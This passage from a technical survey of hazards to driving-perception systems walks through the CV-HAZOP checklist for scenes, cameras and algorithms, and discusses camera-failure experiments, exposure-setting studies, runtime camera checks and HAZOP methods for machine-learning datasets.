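**Unusual shape or pose** (rows 319 and 346) can make an object hard to recognize even when the light reaches the camera intact. A camera flattens a solid object into an outline, and some viewpoints hide the parts that identify it. For example, a bicycle seen from the front is little more than a vertical line. Without depth, size is also hard to tell from distance, since a toy car at 2 m and a real one 20 times as large at 40 m fill the same pixels (row 310). Thin objects also cover few pixels. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a street light, which hardly affects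 a stereo algorithm's average error but could be disastrous for a self-driving car to miss.

A person lying on the road is also a scene hazard under CV-HAZOP's first-occurrence rule, because the pose comes before the algorithm's error. One could instead blame the algorithm for having learned only upright people. The training data would need attention under either classification.

### Several objects

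When one object blocks another, none of the hidden object's light reaches the camera (rows 608–617). Even a small object can do this when it is near the camera. A pillar 20 cm wide and 1 m from the camera hides a strip about 4 m wide at a distance of 20 m, enough to hide a car seen from behind (row 631). Moving the camera often reveals the hidden object, but this helps less in a crowd, where the people blocking the view are partly hidden by others (row 615).

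Repeated patterns (rows 584–586) give a stereo algorithm several good matches, only one of which is right. It calculates distance as

distance = focal length × baseline / disparity,

where the baseline is the gap between the cameras and the disparity is how far a point shifts between the two images. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.5 m and a fence 20 m away that faces the cameras. The disparity is 25 pixels. If the slats are 20 cm apart, their images are 10 pixels apart. Matching each slat with its neighbour changes the disparity to 35 or 15 pixels, which puts the fence at 14 m or 33 m. The smoothness cost does not correct the error, because all the slats move together.

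Reflections between objects can produce duplicates (rows 687–688). For example, a shop window may show a second copy of a passing cyclist, who appears to be riding inside the shop. A reflecting surface closer to the camera produces a larger reflection, which an algorithm can more easily mistake for a real scene (row 706).

Camouflage is harder to find in the checklist. The seven parameters for the "objects" location are number, positions, occlusion, shadowing, reflectance, transparency and wave properties. None of them covers how the colour or texture of one object compares with that of another. Row 200 describes a medium the colour of an object, and row 466 describes two similar textures that meet on the same object, but the 235 rows for "objects" contain no plain entry for a familiar hazard, a pedestrian whose coat matches the wall behind. This is probably because colour and texture are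 parameters of "object", where the guide words lead an expert to compare a thing with its normal appearance rather than with its background.

### Cases that fit more than one location

A puddle can mirror the sky and look like a bright hole in the road. Water reflects only about 2% of the light when seen from straight above, but roughly 60% when a camera 1.5 m high sees a puddle 20 m ahead. The skylight is normal until it reaches the water, so the first-occurrence rule assigns the hazard to the object's high reflectance (row 479). If the puddle mirrors an oncoming car, the hazard involves the relation between two objects, and rows 687–688 fit better. If it mirrors the sun, the relevant entry is row 6, which lists mirrors that create false light sources. On a hot day, a dry road can look nearly the same because hot air just above the asphalt bends skylight up towards the camera. That is a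 hazard of the medium (row 208), so tests with puddles would not reproduce it.

A printed advertisement on a bus that shows a person clearly matches row 452, which describes a texture that resembles the silhouette of another object. If a projector throws the same picture onto the bus, the hazard moves to the light source (row 102), although row 422, under "object", also mentions a projection wall. If the advertisement is on a luminous screen, the screen is a light source with its own texture. The first-occurrence rule doesn't assign the hazard to the algorithm in any of the three versions, because the misleading picture exists before the algorithm starts work, even though the algorithm should arguably flag a person who appears to float a metre above the road on the side of a bus.

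Falling snow consists of particles in the medium. Once it has settled on a traffic sign, it could be a separate object that covers part of the sign (row 617) or a change to the sign's own surface (row 453). The rule does not decide between the two, because the light is lost at the same place in both descriptions and only the way of counting objects differs. In row 453, the consequence is that the algorithm has less texture to work with and may fail to read the sign. In row 617, the consequence is that the visible part may resemble something else, as when snow covers the left side of the 8 in "80" and leaves a 30. A tester should collect both kinds of image, whichever row they go under.

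At night, an oncoming car's headlights can hide a pedestrian beside it, which is a light-source hazard (row 45). If the task is to detect the car, its headlights are the best evidence for it, but the checklist still puts the relevant failures under light sources. For example, a car with one dead headlight lacks part of its expected pattern of lights and can be mistaken for a motorcycle (rows 9–10). By day, the dead headlight would be a small change in the appearance of an object. Row 66 even includes a light source that casts a shadow "because it is an object too". In the model, each thing in the scene has one role, but a car at night has two, so a tester who reads only the rows for "object" will miss some of the ways to overlook a car.

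## Hazards in the camera and the equipment around it

A camera can lose information the system needs, even when the light reaching the lens carries it all. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers the camera's optics and mechanics in rows 771 to 1118 and its electronics from row 1119. Many of these hazards can occur without a fault, because each camera setting suits some scenes better than others.

### Lens and mounting

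A camera might have a focal length of 6 mm, a lens opening 3 mm wide and pixels 0.006 mm wide. Its focal length then equals 1,000 pixels, so an object 1 m wide appears 100 pixels wide at a distance of 10 m.

A point in the scene is sharp only if the sensor sits exactly where the lens focuses its light. If heat expands the lens barrel and moves the lens by 0.03 mm, each point becomes a disc 0.03 × 3/6 = 0.015 mm wide, or 2.5 pixels. The blur weakens edges, and an algorithm can mistake a blurred area for empty space (row 1016). Unexpected sharpness is also a hazard, because software that relies on a blurred background to pick out a person will struggle when both are sharp (rows 1011–1012).

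Every lens surface reflects a little light. When the sun or a headlamp shines into the camera, light that bounces between the surfaces can form bright spots in the shape of the aperture, the opening that limits how much light gets through. These spots, called ghosts, can cover an object, reduce its contrast or look like objects themselves (rows 1058–1060).

Strongly curved lenses also make straight lines look curved (row 982). Software corrects this with a calibration, a set of measurements that assigns each pixel a direction in the scene. Temperature and age change the shape of the lens, and the old correction then adds its own error (row 1002).

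The effect of dirt depends on where it settles. A speck 0.3 mm wide on the front lens is too out of focus to see, but it blocks about 1% of the lens opening and darkens the image by the same amount. On the sensor, the same speck would hide a spot 50 pixels wide. A film of dirt or condensation on the front lens is worse than a speck there because it scatters light across the whole image, as the dirty windscreen did in low sun. Stereo vision has an additional problem because the two lenses are unlikely to be dirty in the same places (row 926). Cracks can block part of the view or look like the edges of objects (rows 993–994), and a broken lens can show parts of the scene more than once (row 921).

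Vibration turns the camera back and forth, which blurs the image (row 864) and can make the video show movement that did not happen (row 866). At 30 frames per second, a camera that shakes 29 times a second produces a video that seems to sway once a second. If the mounting has shifted permanently, the picture stays sharp, but the software calculates wrong positions from it (row 846). A turn of 1° shifts the calculated position of a parked car 50 m away by about 0.9 m, which may be enough to move it from the kerb into the lane.

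### Sensor and data link

The sensor collects light during the exposure, and the electronics then multiply both the signal and the noise by a factor called the gain. Dead pixels keep the same value whatever light falls on them.

Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image one line after another. If the sensor takes 20 ms to get from the top line to the bottom one, an upright post crossing the view at 1,000 pixels per second moves 20 pixels in that time, so it leans in the image. The checklist warns that an algorithm can mistake such effects for movement (row 1134).

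In most colour cameras, each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished image are estimates. They are least reliable where detail is as fine as the filter pattern, so thin grey stripes can turn out coloured. Compression then removes fine or faint detail to save data. In the fog example, the coat and the road differed by only 2 grey levels at 100 m, and compression could easily remove that difference. Zendel and colleagues count this kind of preprocessing as part of the observer, so it belongs to the camera even if it runs on the same computer as the algorithm.

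The data link can deliver frames late or not at all. If the camera never takes the picture, an algorithm may wait for it indefinitely (row 1119). If a frame arrives 100 ms late, a car travelling at 30 m/s has moved another 3 m. Delay can also make a control loop oscillate (row 1122), because the steering keeps correcting for a position the car has left.

Replacing a sensor with a better one can also corrupt the image. If the new sensor has more pixels per line but the software still uses the old width, the software reads the end of the first line as the beginning of the second (row 1154). Each line after that is shifted further out of place.

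### Motion blur

An object that moves during the exposure leaves a streak on the image:

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways speed × exposure time / distance.

If a car crosses at 10 m/s, 10 m in front of the camera, and the exposure takes 10 ms, the blur is

1,000 × 10 × 0.01 / 10 = 10 pixels.

The car is hundreds of pixels long, so it mainly loses its sharp edges. An upright post 5 cm wide on a trailer behind the car is only 5 pixels wide. The exposure smears the post over 15 pixels, and it keeps at most half its contrast at any point.

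When the camera turns, the blur does not depend on distance. It equals the focal length multiplied by the turning speed (in radians per second) and the exposure time. A pothole that turns the camera at 0.5 radians per second (about 29° per second) blurs everything in the picture by 5 pixels. This affects distant pedestrians most because they cover the fewest pixels.

CV-HAZOP lists motion blur in separate rows for a fast light source (row 56), a vibrating camera (row 864), a fast-moving camera (row 904) and a long exposure (row 1121). The streaks can look alike, but the remedies differ. A firmer mounting helps only with vibration, whereas a shorter exposure helps in all four cases. Cutting the exposure from 10 ms to 1 ms reduces the crossing car's blur to 1 pixel, but the camera then collects only a tenth of the light.

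### Flickering lamps

A short exposure also creates a hazard with LED lamps, many of which switch on and off too fast for people to notice. Take an LED that is lit for 1 ms in every 10 ms, and a camera with an exposure of 1 ms. The exposure overlaps the pulse only if it starts less than 1 ms before or after the pulse does. That is a window of 2 ms in every 10 ms, so 80% of randomly timed exposures miss the light entirely. In general,

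share missed = 1 − (lit time + exposure time) / period,

or zero if the result is negative. An exposure of 9 ms always catches some of the light, and one of 10 ms always catches exactly one pulse's worth. But 10 ms was the exposure that blurred the crossing car by 10 pixels, so a single setting cannot avoid both hazards. Some cameras combine a short and a long exposure in one picture. The checklist has entries for that too, because a moving object can then appear twice (rows 1125–1126).

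The chance of missing the lamp in one frame is 80%, and at 25 frames per second the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames is also 80%. The frames are 40 ms apart, exactly four periods of the lamp, so every exposure falls at the same point in the cycle. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the lamp in all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the lamp runs slightly fast, at 100.01 pulses per second, the exposures drift through its cycle once every 100 seconds, so the lamp is visible for 20 seconds and then invisible for 80. A tester who took single photographs at random times would get the right percentage but miss that a red traffic light can look dark to the camera for more than a minute.

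CV-HAZOP lists this hazard under light sources (row 129), although the lamp works well for human eyes and a longer exposure would solve the problem.

### Equipment around the camera

The checklist has two locations for the camera and none for the equipment around it. Hazards that involve this equipment are scattered among several locations.

| Equipment | What can go wrong | Where a matching entry is |
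|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | Dirt lies in front of the lens | Optomechanics (row 938) |
| Bonnet | It hides part of the road, or mirrors the sun | Optomechanics (rows 918–919), light sources (row 6) |
| Housing | Light leaks in from the side | Optomechanics (rows 922–923) |
| Wiper | It crosses the view at regular intervals | Optomechanics (row 927), objects (rows 608–617) |
| Heating | Warmth changes the lens, or ice stays on it because the heater has failed | Optomechanics (rows 1002 and 938) |
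| Artificial lighting | A lamp flickers, or a flash and the shutter are out of step | Light sources (row 129), optomechanics (row 936) |
| Cable | The signal to take a picture does not arrive | Electronics (row 1119) |
| Clock | The exposure comes too early or too late | Electronics (rows 1143–1147) |
| Calibration between cameras | The lens has changed since the calibration, or the two images have different optical errors | Optomechanics (rows 1003 and 882) |

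Several of these matches are loose. Row 927, for example, describes transparency that changes periodically but does not mention wipers, so readers have to make that connection themselves. A team using the checklist for a vehicle would benefit from going through the vehicle's parts list separately, as in an FMEA, and asking how each part near the camera could affect the image.

The camera housing can cause harm even when the image is perfect. If a robot's control software has the wrong position for the housing, the robot can knock the camera against something (rows 885–886).

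Clocks and calibration matter most when a system has several cameras. If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.5 m apart, a car 10 m away has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 50 pixels. If the car crosses at 10 m/s and one camera takes its picture 5 ms after the other, the car moves 5 pixels between the two pictures. Depending on the direction, the disparity becomes 55 or 45 pixels, and the calculated distance becomes 9.1 m or 11.1 m. The calculated distance to parked cars is still correct, so a test with only stationary objects would not reveal the problem.

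In a stereo camera, a calibration error affects distant objects most. If one of the two cameras turns sideways by 0.06°, its image shifts by about 1 pixel. An object 100 m away has a disparity of 5 pixels, and the shift changes this to 4 or 6, so the software puts the object at 125 m or 83 m.

### A catalogue of camera failures

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), Andrea Ceccarelli and Francesco Secci of the University of Florence carried out an FMEA of five camera components: the lens, the camera body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor, which turns raw sensor data into a finished picture. They then searched the literature for failures they had missed. The paper is an extended version of a conference paper from the same year.

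Their list has 26 failures, including dead pixels, scratches, ice, salt corrosion, lubricant that evaporates in the heat, and bright lines where a lidar's laser has damaged the sensor. They consider laser damage very rare. They found published remedies for nearly every individual failure, including a lens heater patented in 1948, but no coordinated approach to the whole set.

An FMEA normally ends with a risk rating that combines how likely each failure is and how severe its effects are. Ceccarelli and Secci had no data for credible ratings, so they simulated the failures and measured their effects. Their results therefore rank failures only by severity, and a failure that ranks high may still be too rare to matter.

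In the first test, they altered photographs of street scenes from the KITTI collection in 130 ways and gave them to six car detectors, four for single cameras and two for stereo cameras. Some alterations were simple calculations, such as adding noise. For others, they laid pictures of real dirt, cracks, rain and ice over the photographs. For the stereo detectors, they altered the image from only one of the two cameras.

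The tests measured average precision, a score that reaches 100% if a detector finds every car and reports nothing else. On clean images, all six detectors scored between 86% and 90% for the outlines of cars in the picture. With a blur of 10 pixels, none scored above 60%, although a person could still make out the cars. Uncorrected colour fringes, which arise because a lens bends each colour differently, reduced all six outline scores by more than half in the strongest version. The two stereo detectors also locate cars in three dimensions, and both scored below 10% on that task in every version of the colour fringes. One of them, DSGN, fell from 71% to about 1%, even though one of its two images was intact. A stereo system needs both images to calculate a distance, so its second camera is not automatically a spare.

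In the second test, an agent steered a car in the simulator Carla using only its front camera and its speed. Ceccarelli and Secci chose 17 of the alterations and did 150 runs with each, applying it to every frame, and another 150 with clean images. The routes were straight, had one turn, or led freely through the town. The 2,700 runs amounted to about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time, and ended at once if it hit something.

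| Simulated failure | Car detectors | Driving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | Lost at most 4 percentage points, even with 500 of them | 5 collisions with one dead pixel, against 4 with clean images |
| Dark bands | Lost at most 4 points | 6 collisions |
| Broken or scratched lens | Lost at most 6 points on average | Among the five worst |
| Strong blur | All below 60% | Among the five worst |
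| Condensation | Severe losses in the worst case | Among the five worst |

The other two in the worst group were noise and a completely black image. With 150 runs each, the differences between 4, 5 and 6 collisions could easily be chance, but the large differences show that a ranking for one task does not carry over to another. The car detectors coped with most scratches, while the driving agent did badly with a broken lens. Part of the reason may be that the detectors saw 16 different pictures of scratched lenses and the agent only one. The agent's camera also had a resolution of 384 × 160 pixels, so a 12-pixel blur covered a much larger share of its view than of a KITTI photograph.

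The agent's developers had included blurred and noisy images in its training, but blur and noise still caused some of its worst failures.

The success rate alone is a poor guide. Some runs with a black image succeeded because the road was straight and nothing was in the way. In other runs, the agent stopped for another vehicle and never set off again, which counted as a failure but not as a collision. Ranking the camera failures by success rate therefore gave a different order from ranking them by collisions.

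Later work has added more to the catalogue of faults than to the measurements of their effects. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, took many of their camera entries from Secci and Ceccarelli and added lidar and radar faults. They sort faults by root cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The Florence experiments and CV-HAZOP both leave out combined faults, since they consider deviations one at a time. Possenti and colleagues' public toolkit has 94 routines that imitate faults, 41 of them for cameras, each with four levels of severity. They show how the faults change recorded images but give no scores for detectors, so their results can't be used to check whether current models would produce the same ranking as those of 2020. They also note that public datasets for difficult driving conditions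 mostly contain bad weather, with few hardware, calibration or software faults.

### Shutter speed and gain

Ceccarelli and Secci simulated brightness errors on finished photographs. An earlier experiment changed the settings of a real camera. Wu and Tsotsos (2017), in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, photographed a bicycle, a bottle, a chair, a potted plant and a monitor with 8 exposure times and 8 levels of gain, at 7 levels of light. This gave 5 × 64 × 7 = 2,240 images. (The paper names only six of the light levels, from 50 to 3,200 lux, roughly from a dim room to a very bright one.)

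The tests covered four object detectors of the time. Two, DPM and BoW, used hand-designed image features, and the other two, R-CNN and SPP-net, used neural networks. At each light level, each detector worked with only some of the 64 settings, and the best setting differed between detectors. DPM worked with the widest range of settings but got steadily worse as the gain rose, possibly because of the noise.

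Most cameras use auto-exposure, which aims for a certain average brightness. This can go wrong when the background is much darker than the object. In one experiment in dim light, auto-exposure set a long exposure and a high gain, which overexposed the area around the object and added noise.

Wu and Tsotsos therefore proposed a different method. A light sensor measures the surroundings, and the system looks up which settings worked best for its detector at that light level. They smoothed the lookup tables to remove outliers and tried three strengths of smoothing. The scores are mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1:

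| Detector | Auto-exposure | Settings from the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| DPM | 0.48 | 0.51–0.60 |
| BoW | 0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| R-CNN | 0.61 | 0.56–0.60 |
| SPP-net | 0.63 | 0.66–0.69 |

The text of the paper lists R-CNN among the detectors that improved significantly, but in the results it did slightly better with auto-exposure.

The experiment is too small to give exact settings. Each combination of light, exposure and gain had only five images, one per object, so a single missed bottle changed the score noticeably. For DPM at 800 lux, 13 of the 64 settings tied for first place. The exposure times were also evenly spaced, at about 0.02, 3, 6 ms and so on up to 22 ms. The experiment included nothing between the first two, although the second is nearly 200 times as long as the first and cameras often need exposures in that range in bright sunlight.

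The detectors probably worked better at some camera settings than others because they had learned from photographs taken with a narrow range of settings. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, checked this for COCO, a large collection of photographs from the website Flickr. Camera settings were available for a little under 60% of the images, and nearly 90% of these had a short exposure and an ISO value (the photographer's measure of gain) of no more than 800. Four newer detectors trained on COCO performed as expected in that range and erratically outside it. Tsotsos and colleagues caution that some of the groups outside it contained few images and that the objects in them may have differed too. The shortest exposure group ran from zero to an eighth of a second, which covers every exposure in the 2017 experiment,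 so the study is better evidence about gain than about the millisecond exposures that matter for motion blur.

All of these detectors are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The test would be easy to repeat, and a developer who knows the settings of the camera the system will use can at least check whether the training images cover them.

### Checking the camera during operation

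A lens can get dirty after the system has been tested and released, so the system has to check its camera while it runs. This check should prevent the failure in row 909, where the camera is blind, does not detect it, and continues to deliver data. Tesla's degradation detector, which NHTSA is investigating, is one such check.

Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016), in *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, tried two simple checks on a stereo camera for farm machinery. The first used a histogram, a count of how many pixels have each brightness value. It required at least 10% of the possible values to occur in the image, which is 26 of the 256 values in an 8-bit image. A covered lens fails this check because it produces an almost uniformly black picture with only a few values.

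The second check used a known landmark, a white square with a black cross that was always in the lower part of the view. The software had to find more than 900 three-dimensional points where the landmark should have been. This tests more than the lens, because the points appear only if every step from the raw images to the calculated distances has worked. If either check failed, the software could stop the machine and call an operator.

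The checks detected a fully covered lens, but both missed the problem when Ingibergsson and colleagues covered the lenses only partly. The uncovered part of the picture still contained plenty of brightness values, and the landmark was still visible. They suggested examining how the brightness values are distributed, which might catch some of these cases.

Gradual loss is even harder to detect, partly because the camera compensates for it. Suppose a film of dirt slowly blocks half the light. Auto-exposure lengthens the exposure from 5 ms to 10 ms, which keeps the average brightness the same and the histogram much as it was, but doubles the motion blur. A check that also reads the exposure time and gain is more likely to detect the problem, provided it can distinguish a dirty lens from a cloudy day.

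A check that compares contrast with a recent average can miss dirt that builds up slowly on the lens. Suppose it raises an alarm when contrast falls 10% below the average of the previous seven days, and dirt removes one percentage point of the original contrast per day. After 50 days, contrast is at 50% of the original and the average of the previous week is 54%. That is a drop of only about 7%, so there is no alarm. A fixed reference from the day of installation would avoid this. But contrast also depends on the scene, and a fixed limit strict enough to catch thin dirt will raise false alarms in fog or in front of a plain wall. In fog, the alarm may be right that the picture is poor, but cleaning the lens will not help.

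A landmark keeps the scene constant, but only in one place and at one distance. The stereo camera that had turned by 0.06° and measured 125 m instead of 100 m would still pass a check like the one above if the landmark were 2 m away. At that distance the disparity is 250 pixels, so an error of 1 pixel changes the calculated distance by only 8 mm. A landmark also does not reveal a frozen picture. If the data link repeats the last good frame, the histogram is normal and the landmark is where it should be. Detecting this requires a frame counter or a time stamp from the camera.

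The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues could help measure these weaknesses, because it labels every altered frame with the type and severity of the fault. A tester could imitate a gradual loss by stepping through the four levels of severity, to see whether the check responds before the model starts to miss objects.

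## Hazards in the algorithm

The last 193 rows of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* (1277 to 1469) concern the software that interprets the image. They cover six parameters, one of which is named "parameters" and refers to program settings such as thresholds.

| Parameter of the algorithm | What it describes | A hazard from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Settings | A value is in the wrong unit (row 1284) |
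| History | Earlier frames that the software remembers | After a restart, the software uses data from its last run (row 1307) |
| Models | What the software assumes or has learned about the world | Training stopped before it had covered all relevant situations (row 1378) |
| Calibration | Measurements of the camera's geometry | The calibration object was closer than the software assumed (row 1407) |
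| Real-time performance | Whether results arrive on time | An occasional result comes too late (row 1427) |
| Runtime environment | The computer and the other programs on it | The wrong version of a program starts (row 1456) |

The entry on calibration, row 1407, gives an underestimate as the consequence where it should give an overestimate. Suppose a lens has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the calibration board is 1.9 m away instead of the 2 m that the software assumes. The board looks larger than it would at 2 m, so the software calculates a focal length of 1,000 × 2 / 1.9, or about 1,053 pixels.

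### Rounding, timing, memory and assumptions

Zendel and colleagues name rounding as one way an algorithm loses information, but none of the 193 rows mentions it. The closest entries concern the camera's electronics; for example, a sensor with too few brightness levels makes measurements less precise (row 1256). Rounding inside the algorithm can matter just as much. Suppose two cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.5 m. If the software rounds disparities to whole pixels, every object between about 91 m and 111 m away gets a disparity of 5 and a calculated distance of 100 m. At 10 m, the same rounding causes an error of only about 10 cm.

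Many entries concern timing. When a camera does not supply the time of each exposure, the software may estimate it by subtracting an assumed delay from the image's arrival time (row 1436). If the assumed delay is 20 ms and the true delay is 60 ms, the software misplaces a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s by 20 cm.

Software can also run too fast and use the same input several times (row 1438). Suppose each measurement of a car's position has a typical error of 1 m. The average of four independent measurements has a typical error of 0.5 m. If the software reads one measurement four times and treats the readings as independent, it calculates a typical error of 0.5 m when the real one is still 1 m.

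Corrupted memory can add noise, invalidate a result or crash the program (rows 1449–1451). One wrong bit in an 8-bit pixel changes its brightness by as little as 1 or as much as 128. Neural networks also keep their weights, the numbers they learned in training, in memory. One wrong bit can turn a weight of 0.5, stored as a standard 32-bit number, into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Unlike a damaged pixel, which lasts only until the next frame, a damaged weight affects every image until the program reloads the model.

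The rows on wrong assumptions are mostly general. Rows 1375–1376, for example, cover a quantity outside the range the model assumes. A program might estimate distance from a person's height in the image by assuming that people are 1.7 m tall. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 m tall and 10 m away is 110 pixels high in the image, so the program estimates the distance as 1,700 / 110, or about 15 m.

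Row 1366 describes software that separates objects from the background with a single brightness threshold for the whole image. Suppose a dark box has a pixel value of 110 and the pale floor around it has 200. In a shadow that removes 60% of the light, these values fall to 44 and 80. Any threshold high enough to classify the sunlit box as an object also classifies the shaded floor as one. A separate threshold for each part of the image would solve the problem.

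### What the list leaves out for trained models

About ten of the 193 rows mention training or learning. They cover hazards such as training on too few variants of a task (row 1353), incorrect labels (row 1365) and a system that keeps learning in operation until it treats a recurring danger as normal (row 1380). These rows are correct but too broad to guide much work. Row 1353, for example, applies to nearly every model and doesn't help identify which variants are missing.

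The rows on light, air and objects are more useful for checking training data. In 2017, Zendel and colleagues wrote that their method is also suited to composing training data, and in an abstract for a talk at Naver Labs Europe, Zendel calls for quality control of both training and test data. A team could check whether its training images include each condition in these rows. This would reveal missing conditions, but not wrong labels or what the model has learned from the images.

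Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but systematic ones do not, and a test may fail to detect them. Suppose a set of dusk images contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the labellers overlook the 200 darkest. A model trained on these labels may fail to detect very dark figures. If the test labels also omit the darkest pedestrians, a model that misses exactly those people gets a perfect score.

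Objects of a class that the model has never seen cause a different problem. Row 1335 predicts that an untrained system will report everything as unknown, but many classifiers have no "unknown" output. They calculate a score for each class they know and convert the scores to probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all classes.

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist, and its scores for a deer are 4, 1 and 0. The probability of "car" is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or about 94%. If the deer fits all three classes badly and the scores are −4, −7 and −8, the probability is still 94%, because only the differences between the scores affect it. Many object detectors score each class separately and can return no detection, but then they may miss the deer.

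The model can be overconfident about familiar classes too. A confidence of 94% should mean that the model is right in about 94 of 100 such cases. If it is right in only 70, software that combines the camera with a radar will give the camera too much weight. Row 1363 covers incorrect confidences, but its only explanation is "wrong probabilities".

A model can also learn a shortcut from the background. If nearly all pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the model can do well in training by relying partly on the stripes. It may then miss a person on a motorway, even in perfect light. This hazard isn't in any algorithm row, and experts using the method can easily overlook it because they expect to see pedestrians on zebra crossings. Testers can look for a shortcut by placing the same person in front of different backgrounds and comparing the results.

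Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, list such spurious correlations among the causes of errors that are hard to predict from the training data. They also warn that retraining can unpredictably affect properties that engineers have already verified. Suppose an old model misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians and a retrained one misses 8. The average has improved, but the new model may have corrected 7 of the old errors while missing 5 pedestrians whom the old one detected. Row 1456 covers a program that starts in the wrong version by mistake, whereas here the developers meant to install the new version.

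### HAZOP for machine-learning components

Later researchers extended HAZOP to the work that produces a model. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) divide a system into three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and the flow of data. The machine-learning lifecycle level includes collecting data, labelling it and choosing training settings. The inner level covers the parts of the model, such as the layers that extract features from an image. Experts apply guide words to each of these items, which Qi and colleagues call nodes.

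Some of the guide words have new meanings. "Less" refers to the amount of data, and "part of" to an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable", which refers to data that people cannot label.

Their example is an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera. At the node "labelling", the guide word "wrong" produces the deviation "wrong label":

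1. **Cause:** a person makes a mistake while labelling the images.
2. **Consequence:** the model's predictions become less accurate. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard, because it cannot cause an accident until the robot acts on a prediction.
3. **Effect on the system:** the robot misclassifies something and may crash or fail to turn away from an obstacle.
4. **Remedies:** check the labels, and keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above a set level.

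The reliability figure is of little use if the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, so the team has to check both sets.

Linking the levels is the weakest part of the method. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so that experts who identify "no localisation" at the lifecycle level also consider "no action" at the system level. They concede that this does not work if experts use different words for the same problem. They also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects causes and effects with probabilities, but the probabilities in their example are only illustrative.

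The inner level does not solve the problem of shortcuts either. The published examples attribute wrong outputs to technical choices such as too few layers or an unsuitable learning rate, but a model can learn to detect zebra crossings instead of people even if those choices are sensible. Qi and colleagues also allow the analysis to stop before the inner level if measures at higher levels have dealt with every hazard. For example, an acoustic guidance system could bring the robot to its dock when the camera supplies no data.

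Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse the dataset as a product with its own requirements, design and maintenance. They follow ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and recommend HAZOP for the requirements and design stages. Their example of a deviation is missing data on pedestrians at night. For a car meant to drive at night, a team could apply the guide word "no" to night-time images of pedestrians, meaning that the dataset contains none. The model may then miss people in the dark, so the team would add a requirement for such images, collect and label them, and check the finished dataset against the requirement.

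How the team words that requirement matters. One sample requirement in the paper is a minimum of 10,000 annotated images, which a dataset of images all taken at noon would meet if it were large enough. A count is easy to check, but it is useful for safety only if it applies to a condition that matters, such as pedestrians at night.

Abbaspour and colleagues also discuss independence between training and test data. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a model can score well on one because it trained on the other. Shared locations can cause the same problem. In two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the training and test data often cover the same locations. When researchers separated the locations, the measured performance of mapping software fell significantly. A test dataset could therefore contain every condition on a checklist and still overstate a model's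 performance.

### The pedestrian at dusk

When a model misses a pedestrian at dusk, engineers might blame the light, the camera's exposure, or the lack of dusk images in the training data. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* offers support for all three explanations.

| Explanation | Matching rows | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little light | 3 and 128 | Add headlamps or infrared lighting, or do not operate at dusk | Lamps have a limited range, and a ban makes the system less useful |
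| Too short an exposure | 1124 | Expose for longer, or use a wider lens opening or a more sensitive sensor | A longer exposure increases motion blur |
| Too few dusk images in training | 1353 and 1378 | Collect and label dusk images, then retrain | The team has to repeat earlier tests, because other behaviour may change |

The first-occurrence rule favours the light, because it changed before the camera or the model was involved. But two rows under light sources also refer to training. Row 30 lists a lower detection rate if the light comes from a different position than in the training data, and row 84 lists missed detections if its spectrum differs from the trained one. "Less" can also be relative to the training images, and for a model trained only at dusk, noon light would be a deviation. The first and third engineers may therefore be describing the same mismatch.

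The third engineer's view would be best supported if a second model found the pedestrian in the same frame. The frame would then contain enough information, and better training could probably help the first model use it. A second model could plausibly succeed if the coat had a pixel value of 20 and the road 40. Half an hour later, the sensor may record both as 0, and better training cannot help, just as it could not with the overexposed coat in the windscreen example.

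The engineers can settle much of the dispute by changing one thing at a time. They could photograph the scene again with a longer exposure, then with an extra lamp, and give the original frame to a model trained on dusk images. Any change that restores the detection is a possible remedy, and several may work. If the longer exposure works, that does not prove the original frame lacked information, because the brighter picture may look more like the training images. If nothing works, the frame is a negative test case, and the system should report that it cannot see well enough.

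The first-occurrence rule helps testers reproduce the failure, but they should not use it to choose the repair. The record should also include more than a row number, because analysts may interpret the same general entry in considerably different ways, as Zendel and colleagues warned in 2017. A note that the model detected the pedestrian at 20 ms but not at 5 ms would be more useful to whoever fixes the problem.

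### Accidents and attacks

The checklist covers conditions that arise by accident, but a deliberate attack can use the same physical effects. Sunlight through railings can cast stripes on a road (row 102), and so can a person with a projector. Accidental stripes will rarely fall where they mislead a lane detector, but an attacker with a copy of the model can try thousands of patterns and project the most harmful one whenever a car approaches. A low accident rate or a good result on ordinary stripes is therefore not evidence that the system can withstand an attack. Qi and colleagues record attacks separately from hazards, as threats, and use the guide word "perturbed" for them. For example, they call a dataset that an attacker has contaminated a "perturbed dataset", and suggest checking where the data came from. Abbaspour and colleagues leave the security of datasets to future research.

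## Other hazard catalogues and how they classify failures

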